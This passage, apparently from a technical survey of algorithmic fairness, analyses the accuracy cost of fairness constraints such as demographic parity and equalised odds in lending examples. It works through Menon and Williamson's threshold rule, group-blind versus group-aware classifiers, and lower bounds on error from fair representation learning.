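This rule never accepts someone who is certain to default, however large λ is. The rule for demographic parity accepts such people from the disadvantaged group once λ is large enough, because accepting anyone from that group narrows the gap in selection rates. This is the formal version of Hardt and colleagues' complaint that demographic parity can reward a lender for accepting people who won't repay.

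### Two logistic regressions

The rule suggests a simple algorithm, which is to train one model to estimate the target probability and another to estimate the group probability, then put both estimates into the formula. Menon and Williamson used logistic regression for both. A lender that is allowed to use the attribute needs only the model of the target, with a threshold for each group. Changing λ requires moving the thresholds but no retraining.

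Other methods at the time built the fairness requirement into training. Selection rates jump whenever someone crosses the threshold, which makes them hard to optimise directly, so these methods used a smooth substitute. Menon and Williamson objected that the combined problem can have many local optima, so training may settle on a poor one. They also objected that a classifier that looks fair by the substitute measure may not be fair by the real one. Estimating the two probabilities separately avoids both difficulties.

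Menon and Williamson compared their algorithm, which uses two logistic regressions, with a method by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues that limits the covariance between the classifier's score and the protected attribute. They tested both on German credit records, where the protected attribute was whether a person was over 25. They varied each method's tuning parameter and measured the balanced error in predicting the target and the difference in selection rates. The methods performed similarly, but Menon and Williamson's had the lower error at the strictest levels of fairness.

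On 10,000 artificial records, the two logistic regressions did slightly worse than Zafar's method at high levels of fairness. Menon and Williamson suspected that logistic regression was the wrong model, because it draws a straight boundary between the classes and the best boundary in these data was curved. When they gave both methods squared features, which allow curved boundaries, their own did slightly better. The proof that their method is optimal assumes the true probabilities are known, but the algorithm only has estimates, so the method can lose its advantage if either probability is modeled poorly.

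These tests show that the algorithm is reasonable, but they are too small to show that it is better than competing algorithms. Menon and Williamson left open how much is lost by working from a limited sample, and whether the algorithm always approaches the optimal rule as the data grow. They also note that the lender has to tune λ, and also c̄ if fairness is measured by the ratio of selection rates. Their analysis covers only two groups.

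### What group-blindness costs

A group-blind lender has to apply its correction to people who probably belong to a group, including some who don't. Of every ten applicants with a 0.9 probability of belonging to group 1, one belongs to group 0. Suppose all ten have a 55% chance of repaying. With λ at 0.2, the group-blind rule refuses them all, while the group-aware rule accepts the member of group 0, whose threshold is 0.4. If the groups are the same size, refusing all ten narrows the gap only as much as refusing eight members of group 1 would, because the refusal in group 0 offsets one of the nine in group 1.

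Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, illustrated this with simulated hiring records. In the simulation, past hiring depended only on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. Women also had longer hair. Without a fairness constraint, a classifier was 96% accurate but hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A classifier trained with Zafar's method, which used sex in training but not in the decisions, hired women at 105% of the rate for men, but its accuracy was 74%.

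It did so partly by favouring long hair. Some women with more than 12 years of experience lost their jobs offers because their hair was short, and some men with too little experience got offers because theirs was long. This isn't a quirk of Zafar's method. Hair length has no effect on the target probability in these records, but it does change the group probability, so Menon and Williamson's group-blind rule would use it too. (Not all of the lost accuracy comes from ignoring sex. A group-aware employer would also have to pass over experienced men or hire inexperienced women to equalise the rates.)

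Lipton and colleagues extended the argument of Corbett-Davies and colleagues to prove that group-blind rules can't do better than group-aware ones. A group-aware lender can accept the same share of each group as any group-blind rule, but choose the people in each group with the highest target probabilities. This is strictly more accurate unless the group-blind rule already chooses the same people. If the other features fully reveal the group, a group-blind rule can reconstruct it and be just as accurate, but then leaving the attribute out achieves nothing.

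Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Faculty had rated men and women almost equally, so they introduced a bias by changing a quarter of women's positive ratings to negative. The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. Zafar's method changed 43 acceptances in the test data to rejections, including those of five women, whose other features resembled those of male applicants. The method raised the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates from 71.4% to 77.6%, and could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

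The difference looks larger on some public datasets. On census income data, both approaches were right 85% of the time, but the ratio was 29% with Zafar's method and 53% with separate thresholds. Some of this gap comes from Zafar's method rather than from group-blindness. On credit card data, the method lowered accuracy from the unconstrained classifier's 82% to 74% and made the ratio slightly worse. The unconstrained classifier was also group-blind, so Zafar's method was far from the best group-blind rule. The proof shows that group-blindness worsens the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, but these comparisons probably exaggerate how much.

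A group-aware lender also keeps the ranking within each group, so nobody loses a loan to a less creditworthy member of their own group. It can also ensure that no member of the disadvantaged group loses out, by only lowering that group's threshold. A group-blind lender can't guarantee either of these. Lipton and colleagues add that banning use of the attribute gives lenders a reason to collect features like hair length, which help identify the group but don't help predict repayment.

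Group-aware rules still face the objection from Corbett-Davies and colleagues that they treat equally risky people differently. Menon and Williamson acknowledge in an appendix that, under a standard definition of discrimination they quote from Wikipedia, the only non-discriminatory approach is to ignore protected attributes entirely and accept whatever outcome follows. They leave this tension unresolved. Their group-blind rule also faces the Corbett-Davies objection, because it still raises the threshold for people who seem likely to belong to group 1.

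### Finding λ, and extending the rule

Menon and Williamson's formula gives the form of the best rule for a given λ, but a lender still has to find the λ it needs. Trying many values is easy with two groups and one constraint, but with several groups or constraints there are many combinations to try.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, gave a way to compute the answer. They set a lower and an upper limit on each group's rate, and give each group its own λ. A lender that minimises errors should then accept when

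η(x) − 1/2 + λ₁ψ₁(x) + λ₂ψ₂(x) + … > 0

where ψᵢ(x) measures how much accepting people with features x raises the rate for group i. They find all the λs together by minimising a convex function, which has no misleading local minima. The rate can be the selection rate, the true positive rate, or many others. The method also covers measures that depend on who gets accepted, such as the share of accepted applicants who default. Their theorem states the rule without any randomness, however, and so overlooks the ties that Alabdulmohsin's example involves.

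Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, objected that λ is tied only implicitly to the fairness a lender wants. They wrote the group-aware thresholds in terms of the permitted difference in selection rates, δ. For a lender that minimises errors, the thresholds are

group 0: 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

group 1: 1/2 + t/(2p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. If the ordinary classifier already keeps the difference within δ, t is zero. Otherwise t is the value that brings the difference down to δ. The difference only ever shrinks as the thresholds move apart, until the rates cross, so a computer can find t by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

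Suppose the groups are equally large, and target probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 1 in group 1. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone selects 37.5% of group 0 and 62.5% of group 1. If the lender may keep a difference of 10 percentage points between the selection rates, t is 0.06, and thresholds of 0.44 and 0.56 select 45% and 55%. For exact parity t is 0.1, which gives thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 and selects half of each group. These are the same thresholds as in the earlier example with λ = 0.2, which gives exact parity in this population but could leave a large gap or reverse it in another.

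Zeng and colleagues have since replaced this report with a longer paper, published in 2024, that covers a wider class of constraints and methods that act before or during training. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, handle several constraints at once by choosing at random between thresholds within each group. On the COMPAS data and census income records, their method came close to satisfying demographic parity, equalised odds and equal accuracy of positive predictions together, and lost about as much accuracy as an idealised benchmark. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems of 2016, because the criteria hold only approximately.

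The idea of predicting the target and the group separately has also been applied to large language models. For models that a company can query but not retrain, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes collecting the model's predictions about both the target and the group, then training a small fair classifier on them. The method does not need the group attribute when making decisions.

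Papers from 2026 still start from the 2018 rule. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, return to Menon and Williamson's worry about smooth substitutes for error and unfairness. They ask when a classifier trained on both substitutes would make the same decisions as the optimal rule, given unlimited data. The answer depends on how the two substitutes fit together as well as on whether each is sound by itself. Song and colleagues give a checkable condition on the substitutes' slopes at the decision boundary, and show that suitably matched versions of three standard choices, including the one behind logistic regression, satisfy it. The problem that Menon and Williamson identified in 2017 can therefore be avoided. Sharma and colleagues use thresholds that depend on λ to estimate the fairness frontier from data.

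Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, keep the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues but change the features they are applied to. They train a neural network to produce features for which relaxing the fairness requirement recovers as much accuracy as possible. A company can then adjust the thresholds when regulations change, without retraining the network. On four datasets, including two of face images, their method gave a better overall trade-off than thresholds on ordinary features, although on census income data the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

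Sakata and Fukuchi consider only a yes-or-no target and two groups. They note that the best fair classifier no longer has simple thresholds when there are more than two possible outcomes or when groups are defined by several attributes at once. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) offers ways to characterise and approximate the best trade-off for more than two outcomes, including when decisions are made without the protected attribute.

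## 2018: the size of the cost, and when it is zero

Menon and Williamson's rule also gives the size of the cost. The fair rule and the ordinary rule classify most applicants the same way, and the whole cost comes from the applicants they classify differently.

### The price of a reversed decision

Accepting an applicant with features x, instead of refusing them, changes the lender's cost-sensitive risk by c − η(x). If η(x) is above c, the ordinary rule accepts, so a constraint that forces a refusal adds η(x) − c to the risk. If η(x) is below c, a constraint that forces an acceptance adds c − η(x). Either way, the reversal adds the distance between the target probability and the threshold. Decisions that stay the same add nothing, so

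cost of fairness = average over the population of |η(X) − c| × r(X)

where r(x) is 1 if the constraint reverses the decision for people with features x and 0 if it doesn't. If the fair rule tosses a coin for some people, r(x) is the probability of a reversal. This is Proposition 8 in the conference paper.

The lender with c = 0.9 makes $100 on a good loan and loses $900 on a default. Refusing an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying adds 0.05 to the risk. In dollars, the lender gives up an expected profit of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or $50. Refusing someone with a 91% chance costs only $10.

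Celis and colleagues prove the same formula for the error rate and for a wider class of constraints. At c = 1/2 the error rate is twice the cost-sensitive risk, so the loss of accuracy is twice the average in the formula. For example, refusing an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1, because the lender's chance of being wrong rises from 45% to 55%. The fairness criterion determines whose decisions change, but it doesn't affect how much accuracy is lost with each change.

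### Alignment

Under demographic parity, the fair rule accepts when η(x) − c is greater than λ(η̄(x) − c̄). Suppose λ is positive, which means group 1 has the higher selection rate to begin with. An applicant with η(x) above c loses their loan only if the right-hand side is at least as large as the left, which requires η̄(x) to be above c̄. An applicant with η(x) below c gains a loan only if the right-hand side is more negative than the left, which requires η̄(x) to be below c̄.

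Everyone whose decision changes has a target probability and a group probability that are both above or both below their thresholds. These people are either good risks who probably belong to group 1 or bad risks who probably belong to group 0, so the cost comes from alignment between the two probabilities.

The conference paper confuses matters by calling the quantity in the formula "disalignment" and saying that a high value weakens the effect of the constraint. That can't be right for this formula, because the quantity is the cost. The remark does fit a different formula, which appears in Menon and Williamson's preprint and measures how fair the ordinary classifier already is. Fairness here means that someone who guesses applicants' groups from the lender's decisions does badly:

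risk of guessing from the decisions = lowest possible risk of guessing from the features + average of |η̄(X) − c̄| over people whose η and η̄ lie on opposite sides of their thresholds

The last term measures disalignment. If many people who probably belong to group 0 get loans, and many who probably belong to group 1 don't, the group is hard to predict from the decisions and the constraint requires little change. The first term is high when the group is hard to predict from the features.

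Celis and colleagues say that the cost is small if the quantity that determines the original decision and the correction applied by the constraint usually have the same sign, because a correction with the same sign can't reverse the decision. This is consistent with the result above, although it sounds like the opposite, because the correction is negative for people who probably belong to the favoured group.

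Parity reduces accuracy no less when η and η̄ are completely opposed than when they are completely aligned. When they are opposed, group 0 is the favoured group, so λ is negative and the same argument applies with the signs swapped. Parity reduces accuracy only slightly when the two probabilities are only weakly related.

### The shape of the frontier

In the earlier example, two equally large groups have target probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 1. The ordinary rule is right 71.25% of the time and leaves a gap of 25 percentage points between the selection rates. Exact parity moves the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the decisions for an eighth of each group. The target probabilities of the people affected are on average 0.05 from the ordinary threshold, so accuracy falls by 2 × 0.05 × 12.5 = 1.25 percentage points, to 70%.

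Narrowing the gap from 25 points to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.45 points, and closing the remaining 10 lowers it by another 0.8. The lender begins with applicants who have close to a 50% chance of repaying, so reversing those decisions barely affects accuracy. By the end it is refusing members of group 1 with a 60% chance of repaying, and each refusal loses 0.2 correct decisions on average. Refusing 1% of group 1 means refusing 0.5% of the population, so closing the last point of the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points. This is also the value of t in the thresholds of Zeng and colleagues, so t is the marginal loss of accuracy per point of the gap closed.

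The preprint proves that the frontier is convex if the fairness measure is a cost-sensitive risk, as it is for the difference in selection rates. Each further step of the same size toward fairness therefore costs at least as much as the one before. For the proof, suppose a lender flips a coin for each applicant to decide whether to use the ordinary rule or the fully fair one. On average, this closes half the gap at half the cost of the fully fair rule. The best rule that closes half the gap must do at least as well, so closing half the gap never costs more than half as much as closing all of it.

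The argument fails for the ratio of selection rates, because choosing randomly between two classifiers doesn't generally give the average of their ratios. Suppose one classifier accepts 10% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a ratio of 0.2, and another accepts 5% of each, a ratio of 1. Flipping a coin between them gives rates of 7.5% and 27.5%. The resulting ratio is 0.27, well below the average of 0.6.

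Accuracy also falls faster on real data as the permitted gap shrinks. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, trained classifiers on census income records with different permitted gaps. Tightening the limit from 14 points to 12 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, from 80.8% to 80.7%, while tightening it from 4 points to 2 lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

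At the other end of the frontier, the cost is zero up to the level of fairness that the ordinary classifier already has. The preprint states this as a separate result. For example, a lender whose ordinary rule leaves a gap of 25 points loses nothing if the law permits a gap of 25 points or more. The formula for guessing the group gives that level, so disalignment widens the range over which the cost is zero.

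### The claim about independence

Menon and Williamson say in their informal summary that accuracy and fairness can both be maximal if the target and the protected attribute are independent. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025), a paper mainly about biased data, cites them for the stronger claim that both can be maximal only "in the case of perfect independence".

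The original summary says that independence is enough for a zero cost. The restatement says that it is necessary. Neither is true in general, and one can check both against an exact condition that follows almost directly from the definition of the cost:

The cost of fairness is zero exactly when some optimal classifier already meets the constraint.

If such a classifier exists, the lender can use it and lose nothing. Conversely, if the cost is zero, the best classifier under the constraint makes as few mistakes as the best one without it, so it is itself an optimal classifier.

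The word "some" matters because there can be several optimal classifiers. At c = 1/2, accepting an applicant with an even chance of repaying is as good as refusing them. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) give an extreme example in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*. In lending terms, everyone in one group is certain to repay, and everyone in the other has an even chance. A lender could accept the first group and refuse the second, which makes the acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points. It could also accept everybody, which gives perfect parity with the same error rate (25% if the groups are equally large). The cost of parity is therefore zero, although the base rates are 100% and 50%.

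The preprint's free range misses this possibility because it starts from the particular optimal classifier that refuses everyone exactly at the threshold, and in this example that classifier is as unfair as possible. Menon and Williamson acknowledge in a footnote that other choices can give different levels of fairness. The range they calculate is free, but the full free range can be longer.

Zeng and colleagues sort populations by whether all, some or none of their optimal classifiers are within the permitted gap. If all are, they call the population "automatically fair". If only some are, the lender must choose its decisions at the threshold carefully, but it loses no accuracy. If none are, it has to move the thresholds and lose accuracy.

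This also affects how much a lender loses by working from a limited sample, a question Menon and Williamson left open. Zeng and colleagues derive a lower bound on the extra error of any method. When the constraint has zero cost, the bound has the same form as in ordinary classification. Otherwise, the lender also has to estimate how far to move the thresholds, which can slow learning. This estimate is hardest when few people are near the thresholds, because moving a threshold then barely changes the selection rates, so the data provide little information about where it should be.

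### A perfectly predictable target

Suppose the features settle completely who will repay, and let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates and p₀ and p₁ the groups' shares of the population. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate s. If s is higher than b₀, the lender accepts more people from group 0 than would repay, so at least a share s − b₀ of that group are bad loans. If s is lower than b₀, it turns away at least a share b₀ − s who would have repaid. The same reasoning applies to group 1, so

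error ≥ p₀ × |s − b₀| + p₁ × |s − b₁|

The best s is somewhere between the two base rates, since moving outside that range increases both terms. Within the range, moving s one point closer to a group's base rate saves mistakes in that group and adds them in the other, in proportion to the groups' sizes. The lender should therefore move all the way to the base rate of the larger group. The larger group's term disappears, leaving

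cost = smaller group's share × |b₀ − b₁|

A group-aware lender can achieve this bound by deciding perfectly in the larger group and reversing just enough decisions in the smaller one. The resulting loss of accuracy matches Kamiran and Calders's formula, which gave 10 percentage points for equal groups with base rates of 70% and 50%. The inequality shows that no classifier can do better.

When the target is perfectly predictable, demographic parity has zero cost only if the base rates are equal. In this case, independence is both necessary and sufficient for zero cost, so Leininger and colleagues' version is correct.

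Xian and colleagues prove a version for any number of groups and outcomes that also covers partial parity. With two groups and a yes-or-no target, the lender has to close only the part of the gap that exceeds the permitted difference. If the law permits a 10-point difference, the cost in the example falls from 10 points to 5, and if it permits 20, the cost is zero.

The frontier is a straight line here because every reversal lowers accuracy by the same amount. The preprint illustrates this with a single feature x, spread evenly from −1 to 1. The target is positive for everyone above 0, and everyone above some value t belongs to group 1. (This t is unrelated to Zeng and colleagues' price.) At t = 0, the target and the group are identical, and exact demographic parity would lower accuracy by 50 points, leaving the lender's decisions no more accurate than a coin toss. At t = 0.5, the loss would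 be about 17 points. When Menon and Williamson instead made the probability of a positive target rise smoothly with x, the frontier became curved.

When one kind of mistake costs more than the other, this can change which group's decisions the lender adjusts. A lender with c = 0.9 and two groups of 100 could close the 20-point gap by making 20 bad loans to group 1, at a loss of $18,000, or by refusing 20 good applicants from group 0, at a loss of $2,000. It would refuse the good applicants, and nobody in group 1 would gain a loan. When the groups differ greatly in size, the cheaper adjustment may be in the larger group, so the rule about the smaller group holds only when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

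For a group-blind lender, the formula is only a lower bound. Suppose the features reveal whether an applicant will repay and nothing else. If the lender accepts a share u of the good applicants and a share v of the bad ones, its selection rates are 0.7u + 0.3v and 0.5u + 0.5v, which differ by 0.2(u − v). Parity therefore requires u = v, so the lender can't use what it knows about repayment. Its best option is to accept everyone, which is wrong for 40% of applicants. The cost of parity is 40 points for this lender, compared with 10 for one that can use group membership. If the base rates are equal, the cost is zero for both.

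### Dependence without a cost

Independence is no longer the right condition when the features leave some doubt about the target. The table shows one version of group 0 and two versions of group 1, with both groups equal in size. The lender knows each applicant's group and accepts anyone whose target probability is above 0.5.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, dependent case | Group 1, independent case |
|---|---|---|---|
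| Target probabilities | half 0.9, half 0.1 | half 0.7, half 0.1 | 80% at 0.6, 20% at 0.1 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 87.5% | 96% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 66% |

In the dependent case, the two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, so the target depends on the group. The lender's most accurate classifier accepts the better half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. It is right 85% of the time overall, and the constraint does not reduce its accuracy. This example refutes the claim that accuracy and fairness can both reach their maximum only when the target is independent of the group.

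A group's selection rate is the share of its members above the threshold, while its base rate is the average of all its members' probabilities. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying and one with a 70% chance each count as one acceptance, but they add different amounts to their groups' base rates. Two groups can therefore have the same selection rate but different base rates.

This match depends on the threshold. If defaults were more expensive and the lender set c at 0.8, it would still accept half of group 0 but nobody from group 1. The acceptance rates would then differ by 50 percentage points, and parity would have a cost.

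For exact parity, the example relies on a coincidence, because selection rates would rarely match exactly in a real population with different base rates. But exact independence is just as much of a coincidence. Most practical standards permit some difference, so no coincidence is needed: any population whose ordinary gap is within the limit has a cost of zero. Even outside the limit, the cost can be tiny if many applicants are close to the threshold.

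### Independence with a cost

In the independent case, both base rates are 50%, so an applicant's group alone doesn't help the lender predict repayment. The lender still accepts 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, because the features separate good risks from bad ones fairly well in group 0 but put most people in group 1 slightly above the threshold.

Refusing 30% of group 1, chosen from the applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, achieves parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. Each refusal reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so accuracy falls by 6 points in group 1 and from 78% to 75% overall. Accepting more people from group 0 instead would reduce accuracy four times as much, because the next applicants there have only a 10% chance of repaying. Independence is therefore not sufficient either, so the original summary is false as a general statement.

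Xian and colleagues give a starker example. In one group, a third of people are positive and the features predict perfectly who they are. In the other, everyone has a one-in-three chance of being positive and the features give no further information. The optimal classifier accepts a third of the first group and nobody from the second. If the groups are the same size, the way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to also accept a random third of the second group, which raises the error rate from 16.7% to 22.2%. This 5.6-point increase arises because the features are more informative about one group than about the other.

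Differences in base rates are also a poor guide to the size of the cost. Three populations with equal groups show this:

| Population | Base rates | Cost of exact parity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictable target | 70% and 50% | 10 points |
| Target probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 1 | 40% and 60% | 1.25 points |
| Independent case | 50% and 50% | 3 points |

The first two populations have the same difference in base rates, but the cost of parity is eight times as high in the first. The independent population has no difference in base rates, yet its cost is higher than that of the second.

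Xian and colleagues point out that a stronger kind of independence guarantees a zero cost. It holds when the target probability, given the features and the group, is independent of the group. The whole distribution of target probabilities is then the same in both groups, with the same share of people at 0.9, the same share at 0.6, and so on, so any threshold selects the same share of each group. Equal base rates require only that the two distributions have the same average.

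The cost of parity is zero at every threshold only if the groups' distributions are the same, because the share of people above c must match for every c. A lender whose costs change from year to year can rely on parity having zero cost only under this condition. At a single threshold, the cost can be zero even if the distributions differ, as the dependent case shows.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

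The claim that accuracy and fairness can both be maximal only under independence is false for equal opportunity, even when the target is perfectly predictable, because a perfect classifier always satisfies equal opportunity. In that case, if the base rates differ, demographic parity has a cost but equal opportunity does not.

With imperfect prediction, the order can be reversed, so that equal opportunity lowers accuracy more than parity does. In the dependent case, parity doesn't lower accuracy at all, but equal opportunity fails slightly because the true positive rate is 90% in group 0 and 87.5% in group 1. To raise group 1's rate to 90%, the lender would have to accept a tenth of the group from among applicants with a 10% chance of repaying, which would lower overall accuracy by 4 points. Refusing one in 36 of the good risks in group 0 would instead lower that group's rate to 87.5% and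 reduce overall accuracy by only about 0.56 points, but nobody in group 1 would benefit.

Equal opportunity also has a cost in the independent case, where the true positive rates are 90% and 96%. The lender can equalise them by refusing 5% of group 1, chosen from the applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, at a cost of 0.5 points.

Equal opportunity can have zero cost even with imperfect prediction and very different base rates, if the groups differ only in how many people are certain to default. For example, group 0 could stay as it is in the table, while half of group 1 are certain to default, a quarter have a 90% chance of repaying and a quarter have a 10% chance. The base rates are then 50% and 25%. The true positive rate is 90% in both groups, and the two rates also match at any other threshold, because adding certain defaulters to a group does not affect the people who would repay.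 The cost of demographic parity in this population would be 10 points.

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy, because the extra defaulters lower group 1's false positive rate, which in this example is 3.3%, compared with 10% in the other group. For equalised odds to have zero cost at every threshold, the target probabilities must have the same distribution in both groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. The target probability is a calibrated score, so by the 2016 theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this is possible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

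Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, conclude that the trade-off depends on the fairness measure: demographic parity tends to reduce accuracy, while criteria that compare error rates often reduce it little or not at all. This is right when prediction is nearly perfect, but it isn't a safe rule otherwise. They cite Hardt and colleagues as showing that equal opportunity and equalised odds barely reduce accuracy, yet in Hardt's credit example the two criteria cost the lender about 7% and 20% of its profit.

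The table gives the conditions for a zero cost when the constraint is exact and the classifier may use the protected attribute. The last two columns are for targets that the features don't completely determine.

| Criterion | Perfectly predictable target | Imperfect prediction, one threshold | Imperfect prediction, every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Free only if the base rates are equal | Free if some optimal classifier has equal selection rates | Free only if target probabilities have the same distribution in both groups |
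| Equal opportunity | Always free | Free if some optimal classifier has equal true positive rates | Free only if target probabilities have the same distribution among people with a positive target |
| Equalised odds | Always free | Free if some optimal classifier has equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | Free only if target probabilities have the same distribution in both groups |

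## 2019 to 2026: lower bounds on error, and costs for scores and many groups

Calculating the exact cost of fairness requires the target probability of every applicant, which a lender can only estimate. Base rates are much easier to find, and they are enough for a lower bound on error. As Zhao and Gordon showed in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), the two groups' error rates under demographic parity add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

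error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

The proof is short. As in the previous section's argument for a perfectly predictable target, the error rate in a group is at least the difference between its base rate and its selection rate, and this also holds when the target is noisy. Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate s, so

|b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − s| + |s − b₁| ≤ error in group 0 + error in group 1

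The first step is the triangle inequality: going from b₀ to b₁ by way of s can't be shorter than going directly.

With base rates of 70% and 50%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. If the lender selects the two groups at different rates, the lower bound on the sum falls by the difference between those rates.

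Zhao and Gordon show that the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose everyone in group 1 would repay and nobody in group 0 would. A lender that accepts everyone satisfies parity, with an error rate of 0% in group 1 and 100% in group 0. These add up to 100%, which is also the difference in base rates. A group-aware lender also attains the bound whenever the target is perfectly predictable.

The bound gives both groups the same weight, whatever their size. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error rate can be low even when the error rate in a small group is high. For example, if group 1 is a tenth of the population, an error rate of 20% there adds only 2 percentage points to the total. The bound also implies that the total error is at least the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in base rates. This product equals the cost of parity when the target is perfectly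 predictable, but for any other target it is only a lower limit on the total error.

### The census experiment

Zhao and Gordon were interested in neural networks that learn "fair representations". Such a network turns a person's features into new ones that are supposed to reveal nothing about the person's group. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the group from the new features, while the first is trained to make those predictions fail. If the first network succeeds completely, every classifier that uses the new features satisfies demographic parity, so the bound applies to all of them.

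They tested this on census income records, with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. In these data 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income, so under exact parity the error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. They trained one network without an adversary and four with one, giving more and more weight to hiding a person's sex:

| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates added together | Gap in selection rates |
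|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

Error rises as the weight increases, and Zhao and Gordon take this as confirmation of their theory. But the error rates already added up to 27.5 points without an adversary, well above the bound, so the bound would have held even if fairness had not increased error.

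The last two rows also suggest that much of the lost accuracy had little to do with parity. Raising the weight from 0 to 5 closed 15.7 points of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while raising it from 5 to 50 closed only another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by another 3.5. That second drop more likely comes from the training method, although a frontier does get steeper near exact parity.

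### Total error and extra error

Zhao and Gordon's bound covers total error, including the error a lender would make without any constraint, so it can be above zero even when the cost of fairness is zero. In the dependent case from the previous section, the base rates are 50% and 40%, and the most accurate classifier satisfies parity exactly. Its error rates of 10% and 20% add up to 30 points, above the required 10, and none of this error comes from the constraint.

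In the independent case the base rates are equal, so the bound is zero, but parity lowers accuracy by 3 points.

The bound implies a cost if it exceeds the error rate the lender would have without the parity constraint. With two groups of equal size and base rates of 70% and 50%, parity requires an overall error rate of at least 10%. If the best unconstrained classifier is wrong 4% of the time, parity adds at least 6 percentage points of error. If it is wrong 15% of the time, the bound doesn't show whether parity adds any error.

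Zhao and Gordon summarise their result more strongly, saying that no predictor based on a fair representation can minimise the errors in both groups at once. This is true if the target is perfectly predictable and the base rates differ, but not in general. In the dependent case, for example, let the representation be a single yes-or-no feature that marks the better half of each group. Half of each group has the feature, so it gives no information about group membership, and accepting exactly the people who have it gives the lowest possible error in both groups.

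Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, avoid the bound by changing the fairness criterion. They train the new features to hide the group separately among people with a positive target and among people with a negative one. Every classifier that uses such features satisfies equalised odds. The selection rates can then differ, and the gap between them is

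|b₀ − b₁| × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, and base rates of 70% and 50%, the selection rates are 59% and 45%, a gap of 14 points. Under equalised odds, this gap can't exceed the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect classifier would produce. The lower bound on error falls to zero for a perfect classifier, but a lower bound of zero doesn't mean that equalised odds can be imposed without losing accuracy.

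### Cleaning data for an untrusted user

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) argued in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning* that learning fair representations solves a different problem from finding the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A lender that wants the best trade-off can apply Menon and Williamson's 2018 rule to the original features, and altering the features first can't improve on that. This had made fair representations look hard to justify. The 2019 analysis builds directly on the 2018 rule, and Williamson coauthored both papers.

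Suppose a credit bureau supplies records to a bank, and a regulator doesn't trust the bank to treat groups fairly. The bureau alters the records so that they reveal less about each person's group. The bank sees only the altered records and never learns anyone's group. The regulator then has to check the bureau's work but not every decision the bank makes.

A trusted lender with the original records would minimise the risk on the target minus λ times the risk on the attribute. McNamara and colleagues call the increase in this minimum when the lender has the altered records instead, for the same λ, the cost of mistrust.

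Altering records means the bank can no longer tell some applicants apart. If the fair rule would have given them all the same decision, nothing is lost. Otherwise, the bank has to give the same decision to people whom the rule would have treated differently.

McNamara and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of applicant. Type 1 has a group probability of 0.6 and type 2 has 0.4. With c and c̄ at 0.5 and λ at 1, the fair rule's threshold is 0.6 for type 1 and 0.4 for type 2. If the two types repay with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, the bank accepts both, and the cost of mistrust from merging them is zero. If they repay with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the bank accepts only type 2. Once the types are merged, every applicant has a 0.4 chance of repaying and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank refuses them all and the cost of mistrust is 0.05.

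Type 2 applicants have an even chance of repaying, so refusing them causes as many mistakes as accepting them, and this figure doesn't reflect a loss of accuracy. The rule on the original records gets a better value only because the objective counts any tilt toward group 0 as an improvement. That rule accepts 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, while refusing everybody gives perfect parity. Under a fairness measure that counts a tilt toward either group as unfair, merging the records would do no harm here.

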